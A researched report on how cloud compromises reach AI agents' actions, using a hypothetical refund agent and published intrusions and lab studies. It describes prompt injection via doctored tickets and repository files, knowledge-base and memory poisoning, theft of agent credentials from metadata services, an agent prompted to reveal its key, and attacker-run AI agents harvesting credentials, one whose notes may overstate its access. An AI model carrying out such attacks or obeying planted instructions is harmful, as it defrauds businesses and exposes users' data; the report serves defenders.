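# Cloud-to-agent attack paths: how a compromise in cloud infrastructure reaches the actions of AI agents

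## What a cloud-hosted agent consists of and how a compromise can reach its actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions or outside services the program can call. Companies use agents to answer customers, change records and deploy software. Many of these agents run in the cloud, on computers rented from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Besides its model, such an agent depends on an identity with permissions, stored instructions, code, documents and connections to other systems. People or programs with the right access can change any of these. An attacker who gains that access can alter what the agent does, or use its permissions directly, without having to trick the model in conversation.

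A cloud-to-agent attack path is a chain of steps, each making the next possible, that takes an attacker from first access, in a cloud account or an AI development environment, to a production action. A production action is something an agent does with real effects, such as issuing a refund. Most of the published evidence on such paths comes from security companies that sell defences, and it mixes laboratory demonstrations, owner-authorised tests, and real intrusions. The cloud providers' manuals are better evidence of how the parts of an agent fit together. They describe what a product does and what the provider leaves to the customer.

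### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical online shop runs a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds of up to €200. This design is ordinary. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, extended its agent-hosting platform AgentCore in December 2025. The announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, included a sample rule that lets users with the role of refund agent process refunds only below $200.

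A customer writes in the shop's chat window that a €45 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's website, which has already signed the customer in, passes the message to the agent, and the cloud provider checks that the website has permission to call the agent.

The agent's program, which AWS calls a harness, now assembles a prompt. The prompt starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which here are to follow the refund policy and never refund more than €200. Descriptions of the available tools follow, then the conversation so far and the new message. Before replying to the customer, the model outputs a request to search the knowledge base, a store of documents. The program retrieves the rule that damaged goods qualify for a full refund within 30 days of delivery and adds it to the prompt. The model next requests the order record, which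 shows the price and a delivery six days ago. It then requests a €45 refund.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Agents works* describes the same loop in an older Amazon product. The model interprets the input and selects an action or a search, the program executes it and appends the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. (AWS closed that product to new customers on 30 July 2026 and points them to AgentCore, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*.)

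So far the refund is only text that names a tool and an amount. To move money, the program has to send the call onward. In the shop, the call goes to a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, where a rule compares the amount with €200. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that on AgentCore such rules operate outside the model, and the gateway denies any call that no rule permits. The outcome depends on the rule's exact text, and one sample in that document is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less" but its condition allows only amounts below 500.

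The gateway then calls the refund function, a small piece of code that the cloud runs on demand. One AWS tutorial connects a refund tool in much the same way. The shop's function holds a key for the payment service, which is an outside company, and sends the service this key with the order number and the amount. The payment service checks the key, returns €45 to the customer's card and confirms the refund. The confirmation goes back into the prompt, and the model writes a reply.

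The payment service verified a key and the gateway verified an amount, but neither check concerned the kettle. Only the model decided whether the customer deserved the refund, based on its instructions, one retrieved passage and one order record. The gateway would approve a hundred undeserved refunds of €199 just as it approved this one.

### Identities, credentials and the two planes

On AWS, the shop keeps these resources in an account; the nearest equivalent on Google Cloud is a project. A new AWS account starts with a single sign-in, the root user, which has access to everything in the account. Administrators then create identities with narrower access for people and programs, and attach policies that list which actions each identity may perform, on which resources and under what conditions. A role is an identity that a person or program takes on using temporary credentials. According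 to AWS's *Identity and access management for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, users and roles start with no permissions, so an agent's role can do only what someone has granted it permission to do.

Temporary credentials work almost exactly like permanent keys, except that they expire. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* gives their lifetime as a few minutes to several hours, and the holder can request new ones for as long as the permission to do so lasts. The shop's agent runs under a role that supplies such credentials, called its execution role. Google's counterpart to this role is the service account. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that a customer can attach a service account to a machine, which gives applications on that machine the account's access.

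A running machine obtains its credentials from the metadata service, an internal cloud address that hands them out on request. The service does not distinguish between programs, so in practice the agent's identity belongs to the machine, and anything running there can use it. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explicitly warns that any code or actor inside the agent's virtual machine can collect the role's credentials by calling that address. Google Cloud runs a similar server, which by default returns a token with all the access scopes set for the machine's service account. According to Google Cloud, these tokens last an hour by default.

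Hardik Goel of Microsoft calls this ambient authority. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, an execution environment and the authority available to it. The paper attributes the risk to authority that exceeds the task and spreads through tool calls. For the refund agent, the excess would be anything its role allows beyond searching documents, reading orders and requesting refunds.

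AWS's *Security and access controls* states that if the website calls AgentCore's harness with ordinary cloud credentials, the harness does not pass the user's identity to the tools. It does so only when the caller presents a sign-in token for that user. The invented shop uses cloud credentials, so its refund function can verify that a request came through the agent but not which customer was behind it.

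The control plane is the set of interfaces through which customers create, configure and change cloud resources, and the data plane is the set through which running resources do their work. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* illustrates the difference with storage, where creating a bucket is a control-plane operation and reading and writing the files in it are data-plane operations. For the refund agent, rewriting the system prompt is a control-plane change, and sending the agent a message is data-plane traffic. Both planes need guarding, because an attacker can overwrite the refund policy in its storage bucket using the data plane alone.

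### What can change, and what accepts the change

Guardrails, agent memory and skills played little or no visible role in the kettle refund. Guardrails are configurable filters that check a model's inputs or outputs. Agent memory holds records of earlier sessions for the agent to read later. Skills are bundles of written instructions and scripts that the harness fetches from storage or a code repository when a session needs them. The table lists all the parts of the invented shop's agent. Where platform behaviour matters, the table follows AgentCore, mainly as AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* and the security manual for the harness describe it.

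| Part | Who can normally change it | What accepts the change without a fresh check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the role the agent runs under | Administrators of permissions in the account | Every service the role may call. It applies the role's current permissions, whoever widened them and whichever program on the machine is using them |
| Instructions: system prompt and skills | Anyone with permission to update the agent; for skills, also anyone who can write to the place that stores them | The harness, which supplies skills to the model as trusted input (AWS) |
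| Guardrails, including the €200 rule | Administrators of the gateway and its rules | The gateway, which enforces whatever rules it currently holds. Calls that reach the agent by another route skip them (AWS) |
| Code: the agent's program and the refund function | Developers and the automated build system | The cloud platform, which runs the version that an authorised identity deployed |
| Model and its settings | Anyone with permission to update the agent; callers too, if the website forwards their settings | The harness, which passes extra settings to the model provider unchanged (AWS) |
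| Knowledge base | Staff and programs that can write to the document store | The agent's program, which puts retrieved passages into the prompt |
| Memory | The agent itself, and any other identity that may write to the store | Later sessions, which read the stored records as context |
| Connections: the list of tools, the tools themselves, the payment key | Gateway administrators, the function's developers, the owners of outside services | The payment service, which accepts a request that carries a valid key |
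| Logs | Administrators who configure logging; the agent's role can also write entries | The refund process, which runs whether or not a log entry exists |

The right-hand column lists cases of inherited trust, in which one component trusts another because of its location or origin. Most of this trust is unavoidable. For example, a human could not approve the system prompt afresh for every customer. But it means that anyone with permission to write to a component can, in practice, influence the refunds that depend on it.

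How soon a change to an agent takes effect depends on its endpoint, the fixed address through which callers reach it. Every update to an AgentCore harness creates a new version, which bundles the model, system prompt, tools, memory and limits, and each endpoint points to one version. The default endpoint moves to the newest version automatically, so if the shop uses it, an attacker's new system prompt goes live with the update. AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints* also describes a named production endpoint that stays on its version until somebody moves it. If the shop uses one of these, the attacker also needs permission to update the endpoint. The same applies to code, because a changed container image (the packaged program that the platform runs) also becomes a new version, as AWS's *microVMs* explains.

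Some changes don't need an update. Callers of the harness can specify different skills for a single call, from any storage location or repository. In some configurations, they can also redirect the model request, including its signature and session credentials, to an address they choose. Both are risks only if the shop's website forwards what customers send without removing the fields that control these settings.

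AWS does not treat any of this as a flaw. Under its shared responsibility model, AWS secures the infrastructure, the isolation between sessions and the harness's own code, while the customer is responsible for permissions, agent code, input checks, model settings and the sources of skills. The harness validates the structure of a request but not its meaning. It does prevent callers from running a tool directly, because tools run only when the model requests them. This division is defensible, since a provider cannot reliably tell a malicious refund policy from a generous one, but it leaves the shop to make nearly all the decisions on which an attack path depends.

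### From foothold to refund

Suppose one of the shop's developers accidentally publishes an access key in a public code repository, and an attacker finds it and signs in. This first access is called a foothold. It may be of little use on its own, because the key might work only on a test system.

The attacker searches the test system's settings and finds credentials for a role that maintains the shop's documents, which gives wider access. The role can write to the bucket where the knowledge base keeps the refund policy, so the attacker can now alter a dependency of the agent. The attacker rewrites the policy to promise a full refund on request for any order under €200, with no return or photograph required. Accomplices then order goods, keep them and ask for refunds. The agent looks up the policy, finds that they qualify and pays, so the attacker has caused a production action without touching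 the model, the system prompt or the payment key.

A real attack path can combine or skip some of the four stages. If the leaked key had belonged to someone who edits the refund policy, the foothold would have let the attacker change that dependency without seeking wider access.

In this scenario, the attacker makes the agent itself act. The agent becomes a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party causes to misuse its authority. Support agents are susceptible to this. AWS advises giving an execution role no more privileges than the users who can invoke it have, but a refund agent can hardly follow that advice when those users are the shop's customers, because it exists to issue refunds that they cannot issue themselves.

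An attacker who can run code on the agent's machine could instead act with the agent's authority. The code collects the role's temporary credentials from the metadata service, and the attacker uses them to request refunds from the gateway. This bypasses the model, so the system prompt, the knowledge base and any filter on the model's output have no effect. The €200 rule still applies if the gateway is the only way to reach the refund function, but the attacker can avoid it if the shop also allows the agent's role to call the function directly. AWS gives a similar warning about agents that callers can reach without going through the gateway in front of them.

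The two outcomes call for different repairs. Stolen temporary credentials expire within hours, though an attacker who can still reach the machine can fetch new ones. If the attacker rewrote the policy document, the agent keeps issuing refunds until someone notices and restores it, even after the developer's leaked key is cancelled. Some changes produce both outcomes. For example, an attacker who replaces the agent's code can make it send out its credentials and handle complaints differently.

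### Two neighbouring kinds of attack

Much of the literature on agent security concerns an attacker with no access to the cloud. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working, and the model follows them. Goel assumes such an attacker, who cannot modify the agent's code or infrastructure and works only through untrusted inputs, while the infrastructure functions as designed. In a small laboratory experiment, Goel ran an agent with five tools and no defences through four scenarios, ten times each. The agent was based on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded. It followed instructions hidden in repository files in 90% of runs. It behaved unsafely in every run of two other scenarios, one where its environment contained secrets and one where a pipeline script sent secrets out.

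*Agentic AI’s Shadow Pipeline*, published in 2026 by the security company TrendAI, gives an example closer to the refund agent. An agent reads a doctored support ticket, copies every authentication token out of a database and posts them in a public comment thread. The database is connected through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol standard, and a flaw in that server lets the agent get around a read-only restriction. The article introduces this case and two others as "real-world attacks and tests", but later says that researchers have so far shown the technique only in controlled environments, so it counts as a laboratory demonstration.

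Such attacks differ from the cloud-to-agent path in how the attacker gains the ability to write what the model reads. An outsider can write a support ticket because anyone can, and the shop can at least treat tickets as suspect. An attacker inside the cloud account can change the refund policy or the system prompt, which the agent is supposed to obey. Either kind of attack can also lead to the other. An outsider's planted instruction can induce an agent with command-line access to send out its cloud credentials, giving the outsider a foothold in the account. An intruder who already has cloud access may use it only to plant an instruction in a document.

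Attackers who only use AI as a tool differ from those who act through a victim's agent. TrendAI reports that in May 2026 its researchers documented a lone Russian-speaking fraudster who used stolen API keys and a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini (one manipulated into ignoring its safety rules) to automate a manual fraud campaign. The fraud did not require any victim's agent to act.

### TrendAI's five attack planes

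The same article is one attempt to give the cloud-to-agent path a name and a structure. TrendAI describes a new attack path running "from cloud compute and AI development environments to production agent actions", one that it says most security teams cannot yet see, and divides the weaknesses along it into five attack planes:

- Cloud misconfiguration covers over-broad permissions, secrets written into code and exposed storage.
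- The agent trust boundary is the point where an agent processes untrusted content and cannot tell data from instructions.
- MCP and integration protocols are the connectors between agents and their tools.
- The AI supply chain includes model files, which reviewers cannot compare line by line as they can source code.
- Shadow AI means agents and skills that teams put into service without a security review or an entry in any central inventory.

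These planes are places where things go wrong, not steps in a sequence. In the shop's case, the leaked developer key falls under cloud misconfiguration and gives the attacker a foothold. Shadow AI fits no particular stage but makes all of them harder to find. No plane covers the poisoned refund policy. TrendAI compares its model with a list of ten risks for agent applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It places the poisoning of memory and retrieved documents among the risks that the five planes do not yet cover, although it discusses these risks elsewhere in the article.

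The scheme also covers more than the path its opening sentence describes. Its main case study, the doctored ticket and related attacks, starts with an outsider and needs no access to the cloud account. The case closest to that path is a single access token embedded in an application, which let anyone who found it read and overwrite cloud storage holding model files, software and container images. TrendAI argues that an attacker could then replace files that production systems later load. That is plausible, but the article reports no one doing it, and none of its cases covers the whole path from initial access in the cloud to an agent's action.

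## How attackers enter cloud accounts and AI development environments

How attackers first get in is much better documented than the later stages of these attacks. Since late 2025, security companies and a few victims have described real intrusions into cloud accounts and AI development environments. The attackers mostly used ordinary methods. Some found keys in public storage or old code, and others broke into a weak web application, reached a notebook or agent dashboard that its owner thought was private, or infected a developer's computer.

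### How common these routes are

The broadest figures cover cloud intrusions whether or not they involved AI. For the first half of 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* attributed 47.1% of incidents to weak or absent credentials, 29.4% to misconfigurations and 11.8% to compromised APIs or user interfaces. For the second half, the *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* ranked third-party software first, at 44.5%, and weak or absent credentials second, at 27.2%. The percentages come from a subset of the activity Google observed, so they compare entry routes among known incidents and don't measure what share of customers is exposed.

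Fewer figures are available for AI specifically. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* cites a 2025 measurement by Tenable, which sells tools for finding such weaknesses. Among organisations using Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers, 14% had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one bucket of AI training data, and 5% had at least one overly permissive bucket. A bucket without an explicit block may still be private, so the 5% is probably closer to real exposure. The same page cites an IBM finding that 97% of AI-related breaches hit organisations without proper AI access controls. That figure is little help in judging risk unless we also know what share of organisations with no breach lacked those controls.

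### Keys left in storage

On 28 November 2025, Sysdig, a company that sells cloud monitoring, observed a real intrusion into an AWS account. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs the attack. The unnamed victim had left working access keys in public storage buckets, which also held documents for AI models to retrieve. The attackers were searching for bucket names that followed the conventions of common AI tools, and the victim's bucket names did.

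The keys belonged to a user that the victim had probably created to automate work with Bedrock. This user could read settings across much of the account and change the code of functions in Lambda, the AWS service that runs them. The attacker first tried and failed to take on roles whose names suggested administrator rights. But one existing function ran under a role that had those rights, so the attacker replaced its code with a program that created a new access key for an administrator and returned the key. This took three attempts, the first of which targeted a user called adminGH who was not an administrator. The successful run came eight minutes after the theft of the original keys.

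The attack required no flaw in AWS. Lambda accepted the code because the user had permission to update the function, then ran it with the permissions of the function's role. Under AWS's shared responsibility model, the customer was responsible for keeping the bucket private and limiting the role's permissions.

The attacker controlled six roles and five users. Sysdig counts these as 19 identities because it counts each of the 14 sessions under the six roles separately. The attacker created one of the users as a back door, with full administrator rights. The attacker copied secrets, logs, function code and internal files, then confirmed that the account kept no log of model calls before calling nine models on Bedrock, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1.

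The attacker also started a machine with eight GPUs, which cost $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes for no clear reason. A script in the victim's storage would have created a public URL that gave Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited it, but the attacker lost access before deploying the script.

Brucato and Clark believe that the attacker used a language model throughout. The attacker's mistakes support this view. The attacker tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012, and one script tried to download training code from an Anthropic repository that does not exist. The attack's speed is weak evidence, since a practised intruder could arrive with scripts ready.

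### Weak applications on the internet

In a case that the Israeli security company Sygnia published in July 2026, the attacker used a weakness in an internet-facing application to get AWS credentials. Within about 72 hours, according to Express Computer's *AI supercharges cloud attacks*, the attacker had spread to the victim's source code, build and deployment pipelines, running services and databases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* describes a lone attacker who used AI to do weeks of work in that time, aiming to extort the victim. The attacker gained control of many systems at once and could credibly threaten to disrupt or destroy them, instead of encrypting files as ransomware gangs usually do.

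Sygnia's evidence for AI assistance includes scripts written on the spot and several stolen credentials used almost simultaneously from one source. However, a well-prepared human with good automation might leave similar traces.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case with a similar start. Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the attacker entered through a public programming interface. AI agents then collected passwords and tokens from the victim's code, which the attacker used to get into the system that stored the victim's other secrets. From there the attacker reached the build pipeline and stole cloud keys. The operation took less than ten hours. The evidence of AI use in this case includes the attacker's own statement during ransom negotiations.

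The times in these reports measure different things. Sysdig's eight minutes run from a stolen key to administrator rights, while Sygnia's 72 hours run from first access to control of much of the victim's infrastructure. In the Sysdig case, a security team that reviewed its alerts hourly could easily have been too late to stop the attacker from becoming an administrator.

### Notebooks and agent dashboards

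A notebook is an interactive page in which a programmer writes and runs code, often on a cloud machine. Anyone who gets into an exposed notebook can usually run code on that machine and use any credentials it holds. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud infrastructure* summarises one such intrusion, which Sysdig analysed. On 10 May 2026 an attacker exploited a vulnerable notebook built with marimo, a Python tool. The attacker's AI agent used AWS credentials harvested in the attack to obtain a login key, then passed through the machine that controlled access to the internal network and copied a database. Sysdig concluded from the commands that an agent was choosing them in real time.

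Agent dashboards carry the same risk, and they also let visitors talk to the agents. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March. One of its researchers had been running agents on a personal AWS machine, with a dashboard behind a Google sign-in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, the dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI had written most of it. A flaw silently switched off the sign-in, so anyone could open the dashboard for several days. METR suspects that the attackers found the site by searching public lists of newly issued web certificates for names that suggested language models or agents.

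The attacker then prompted an agent to reveal the key it used to call its model, and added a login key to the machine to keep access. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no money, but it also had no bill that would reveal the theft. METR had no way to cap spending on the key. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* adds that METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages because they regularly run large evaluations.

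METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information. METR replaced its credentials, wiped the researcher's laptop and later added spending alerts where it could. In May, other attackers probed its public systems, including a database interface that METR had exposed by mistake. A bug in that interface could have given them unpublished evaluation data, but they apparently did not find it. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR paid a bounty.

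### Developers' machines

A developer's computer may hold logins for source code, cloud accounts and AI assistants. Google's threat researchers track a criminal group, UNC6780, that targets this combination. The group spreads its malware, Dustmaker, through tampered open-source packages, which can also compromise build systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Dustmaker plants or modifies files in the hidden folders where AI coding assistants keep their project data, so the malware blends in with ordinary development work. The group also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

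In a case from Google Cloud's report for the second half of 2025, attackers moved from a developer's local environment to full administrator access in the cloud in less than 72 hours, with a language model automating the search for credentials. They abused an arrangement in which the cloud platform accepts sign-in tokens from a build service. This is generally good practice because nobody has to store a permanent key, but it also means that an attacker who controls the build service may not need to steal a cloud key.

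### What the attackers wanted

Many of these attackers wanted more credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker, probably after money, had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents to plan, build and run a system that harvested credentials from third parties. The system collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours, not counting the original break-in. It ran from the victim's cloud, so its requests came from legitimate addresses.

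Google also found an exposed server used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that attackers who steal such secrets now also search the configuration files of AI development tools.

Keys to AI services are valuable in themselves, because whoever holds one can use expensive models while the owner pays, and any misuse appears to come from the owner. Sysdig calls the theft of access to cloud-hosted models LLMjacking and says it first identified the practice in May 2024. According to Google, the numbers of buyers and sellers of AI accounts both grew during 2026, and the average advertised price more than doubled.

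An attacker who targeted the AI search company Perplexity in late October and early November 2026 also wanted model access. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) draws on Perplexity's own account. The attacker's agent tried to trick Perplexity's servers into requesting credentials from the cloud metadata service and passing them on. At its peak, it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It also guessed more than 3,300 possible names of secret files in Perplexity's cloud storage. None of this worked, which Perplexity attributes to its checks on outgoing web addresses and on user permissions.

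Perplexity then found the attacker's server, which was itself badly exposed, with more than 10,000 files open to the public. They showed that the agent had got further at two other companies, which Perplexity warned but did not name:

- At the first, the agent found a customer's access token in a repository's history. Someone had deleted the token from the code, but the history kept a copy and the token still worked. The agent used it to take administrator control of the customer's workspace and obtain temporary AWS credentials, but these did not include permission to use Bedrock.
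- At the second, the agent logged in to an exposed management interface on a demonstration system and installed a program that ran commands for the attacker. Over 15 hours it gathered passwords and the credentials of cloud machines. Its attempts to reach Bedrock failed there too.

NDTV Profit's *13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests* (2026) reports that the agent sought credentials for two frontier models on Bedrock at all three companies. The attacker did not explain in the prompt what the models were for. The evidence about Perplexity's own defences includes AWS audit logs, which recorded 3,681 failed file lookups. The evidence about the other two companies is weaker because it comes from the attacking agent's notes, and Perplexity cautions that agents can "misread responses or overstate partial access".

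### Whether anyone changed a production agent

Several of these attackers had enough access to alter an agent. The attacker in the Sysdig case started with permission to rewrite functions, which would be enough to rewrite the refund function in the invented shop, and soon had administrator rights over the whole account. The attacker in the Sygnia case reached source code, deployment pipelines and databases, and the one in the METR case could log in to a machine that ran agents. But not every foothold gives this much access. The AWS credentials from the first company in the Perplexity case did not even allow the agent to call a model.

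None of the intrusions described here involved changes to a production agent. The Sysdig attacker looked for agents and knowledge bases in the victim's account, but the victim used neither. The same sweep covered databases, encryption keys and about eight other services, and the attacker then went after data, model use and computing power. The search is therefore weak evidence of a plan to tamper with agents.

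Three other cases come closer. The attacker in Unit 42's case tried to plant back doors in the files that define the victim's cloud infrastructure, and failed only because the code repository blocked unapproved changes. At least one attacker was therefore willing to alter what a production system loads. Google reports that extortion gangs stole companies' prompts, skills, models and source code in the second quarter of 2026. These gangs could evidently read the instructions that steer AI systems, though changing them would usually take further permissions. The attacker in METR's case made a victim's agent act by getting it to reveal its key, but the agent belonged to a researcher and the attacker manipulated it through conversation.

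Money probably explains much of this. A stolen model key is easy to sell, and the thief doesn't need to know anything about the victim's business. To profit from a doctored refund policy, an attacker has to understand how the shop works, place orders and collect the payments, which takes longer and leaves behind names and addresses.

The record may also be incomplete, because companies can report only what they notice. METR overlooked $600,000 of model use for three weeks. If someone secretly rewrote a shop's refund policy, the shop would see only refunds that followed the rewritten policy. The lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that agents aren't being altered than it would be that keys aren't being stolen, because the use of stolen keys usually appears on a bill eventually.

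## How attackers take over the identity an agent runs under

Cloud credentials with limited permissions, like those in the Perplexity case, can still help an attacker if the account hosts agents. An attacker who runs code on an agent's machine can use the agent's identity, which may have permissions the attacker lacks. In 2026, several security companies published ways to do this on Google's and Amazon's agent platforms. Their findings come from laboratory demonstrations, not actual intrusions.

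### How a platform attaches an identity to an agent

On AWS, whoever creates an agent chooses the role it runs under. AWS then checks that the creator has the PassRole permission for that role and that the role's trust policy lets AgentCore use it.

If the developer does not choose an identity, Google supplies one called a service agent. This is a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can work inside a customer's project. Despite its name, it is not an AI agent. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) point out in *Double Agent* that service agents often receive permissions across the whole project automatically.

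Someone may later change the agent's code or open a session on its machine. For some of these operations, the platform checks only whether the user may perform them, not whether the user already has every permission that the agent's identity has. A user who gets code onto the machine can use the agent's permissions as well as their own, so they gain any permission the agent has that they lacked. For example, a user who only maintains the agent's currency converter could read every customer's conversation if the agent can.

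Shparaga and Hasson of the security company XM Cyber call this a confused deputy attack. In the refund example, the deputy was the agent, and a doctored policy misled it. Here the deputy is the platform, which has the authority to run code under the agent's identity and does so for a user who lacks that authority. Once the code is running, the attacker can collect the identity's credentials from the metadata service and no longer needs the deputy. This has worked in at least one real attack, the Sysdig case, where the attacker exploited the same gap in a Lambda function rather than an agent.

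AgentCore has an operation that runs a command on an agent's machine, which developers can use for maintenance. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* shows that a user with permission for this one operation can run commands as root, the most powerful user on the machine, and read the credentials of the agent's role. The command runs alongside the agent's program, so it doesn't pass through the model or the guardrails.

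An attacker who uses an existing agent must know its identifier and gets only the role it already has. The attacker can use a different role by creating a new agent that runs under it, but this requires PassRole and several other permissions. Ordinary cloud credentials also don't work for calling existing agents that accept only sign-in tokens.

AWS recommends withholding the command permission from anyone who doesn't need to run commands directly, according to BeyondTrust. However, AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes that permission. AWS explains that holders of this policy can attach a role to an agent only if the role has "BedrockAgentCore" in its name. This stops them from attaching an account's unrelated administrator roles, but it depends on people naming roles sensibly, since a role's name doesn't limit what the role can do.

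### Two routes through Google's Vertex AI

In January 2026, XM Cyber published two findings about Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. The first concerns Agent Engine, which hosts the platform's agents. The attacker starts with permission to update an existing agent. This narrow permission does not by itself let the attacker read the agent's conversations or the project's files.

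Agents on this service can have tools written in ordinary Python. Shparaga and Hasson modified a sample currency conversion tool so that it opened a remote command session when it ran. They updated the agent with this version and sent it a question that made it call the tool. Such a question from a legitimate user would have worked too, so an attacker could wait for one.

Updating an agent normally involves uploading its packaged code to a storage bucket, which requires write access to that bucket. The researchers found that Agent Engine accepted a public bucket from any account, so an attacker could use their own bucket and needed no storage permissions in the victim's project.

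From the agent's machine, the researchers obtained a token for the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, the identity that Google attaches to these agents by default. The token gave access to chat sessions and agent memories, and let its holder create log entries and monitoring data. The holder could also list and read files in the project's storage buckets, but not write to them. If the invented shop had used Agent Engine, an attacker with this token could have read the refund policy and the customers' conversations but could not have rewritten the policy in its bucket.

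Shparaga and Hasson emphasise what an attacker could read, but the permissions they list also allow updates to sessions and every operation on memories, including changing them. An attacker could therefore tamper with agents' memories, which may matter more for production actions than the loss of the data.

The second finding concerns Ray, a software library for spreading AI workloads over several machines. Vertex AI can host these machines as a cluster, coordinated by a head node. The attacker starts with permission to list clusters and view their details, both included in the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role. Google's web console nevertheless showed users with these permissions a link to an interactive root session on the head node.

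The head node ran under another default identity, the Custom Code Service Agent. Its role included permission to issue access tokens for service accounts, which could have given access to far more powerful identities. The limited scope of the head node's token prevented this, but the token could still read and write storage buckets, logs and data in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets.

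A Ray cluster is usually part of a development environment and may not run any agents, but an attacker could still use it to reach one. If the shop had a cluster in the project that holds its refund policy, someone with read-only access to Vertex AI could use the cluster's identity to rewrite the policy. XM Cyber did not test rewriting a policy, but doing so requires only the write access that its researchers reported.

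Google told XM Cyber that both services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. This answer is easier to accept for the first finding, because permission to update an agent includes choosing the code it runs, and an administrator can grant it with that in mind. But an administrator who grants a role called Viewer has no reason to expect that it includes a root session and write access to data.

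### What the default identity could reach

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, examined the same Agent Engine identity. The researchers built an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service and returned them in the agent's reply, and they deployed it in a controlled environment. The attack requires someone with permission to deploy an agent, but that person need not be the attacker. Unit 42 warns that attackers can disguise malware as a useful ready-made agent, which a developer then deploys.

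With the stolen credentials, the researchers could read all the data in the customer project's storage buckets, which is more access than an agent that only converts currencies needs. Two security companies found the same excessive permissions, one by updating an agent and the other by deploying one.

The credentials also worked on Google's side of the service. The researchers used them to download container images that form the core of Agent Engine from private repositories that ordinary customer accounts could not open. They could also list other restricted images they had not known about. In the Google-managed project that ran their agent, they found the agent's deployment files, including a serialized copy of its code. They tried to open an internal Google storage bucket named in one of these files, but they lacked permission.

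Reading Google's images exposes proprietary code and may help an attacker find further flaws. Changing them would be much more serious, because other customers' agents might then run the altered code. Google told Unit 42 that controls that nobody can override prevent the service agent from altering production images. Unit 42 accepts that this design blocks such an attack, but describes no test of its own.

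The study also criticises the scopes of the agent's token, which limit the Google services it works with. A request succeeds only if the token's scopes cover the service and the identity has permission for the operation. The default scopes on Agent Engine covered the Google Workspace services Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow them. But Google did not grant the identity permission to use Workspace data by default, so an attacker could not use the stolen token to open anyone's email.

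In the Ray cluster, by contrast, the identity had permission to issue tokens for service accounts, and only its token's narrow scope prevented it from doing so. Agent Engine's broad scopes did not give an attacker access to Workspace at the time, because the agent's identity lacked the necessary permissions, but they are a weakness that could matter later. For example, an administrator who gave that identity access to a shared Drive folder would remove the remaining barrier to that folder.

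After Unit 42 reported its findings, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and agents, and recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account. Google has also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's sample code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not say that this change reduced the default identity's permissions.

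### From one AgentCore agent to the others

In April 2026, Unit 42 published a study of AgentCore that starts after an attacker has taken control of one agent. It traces how far that agent's role extends into the rest of the account.

AWS offered a starter toolkit, a command-line program that sets up an agent and everything it needs. Unless the developer names an existing role, the toolkit generates one. Unit 42 found that many of the generated role's permissions applied to the whole account. In an AWS policy, an asterisk in place of a resource's name covers all resources of that type. The generated role had such wildcards for container images, memory stores, code interpreters and other agents. The first two of these combine into a chain:

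1. The attacker uses the first agent's role to download the container image of a second agent. Unit 42 did this and could read all the files in the image.
2. The attacker searches the image for the identifier of the second agent's memory store. The role already has permission to use every store in the account, but a request must name the store, and the identifier contains characters that are hard to guess. In Unit 42's test, a text file in the image contained it.
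3. The attacker uses the identifier to read the second agent's conversation history or to add false records.

Only an identifier therefore protected each agent's memory from the other agent. Identifiers make poor passwords because developers have little reason to keep them secret and software needs them in its configuration. Unit 42's attack chain works because a permission to download images, which looks unrelated to memory, exposes such an identifier.

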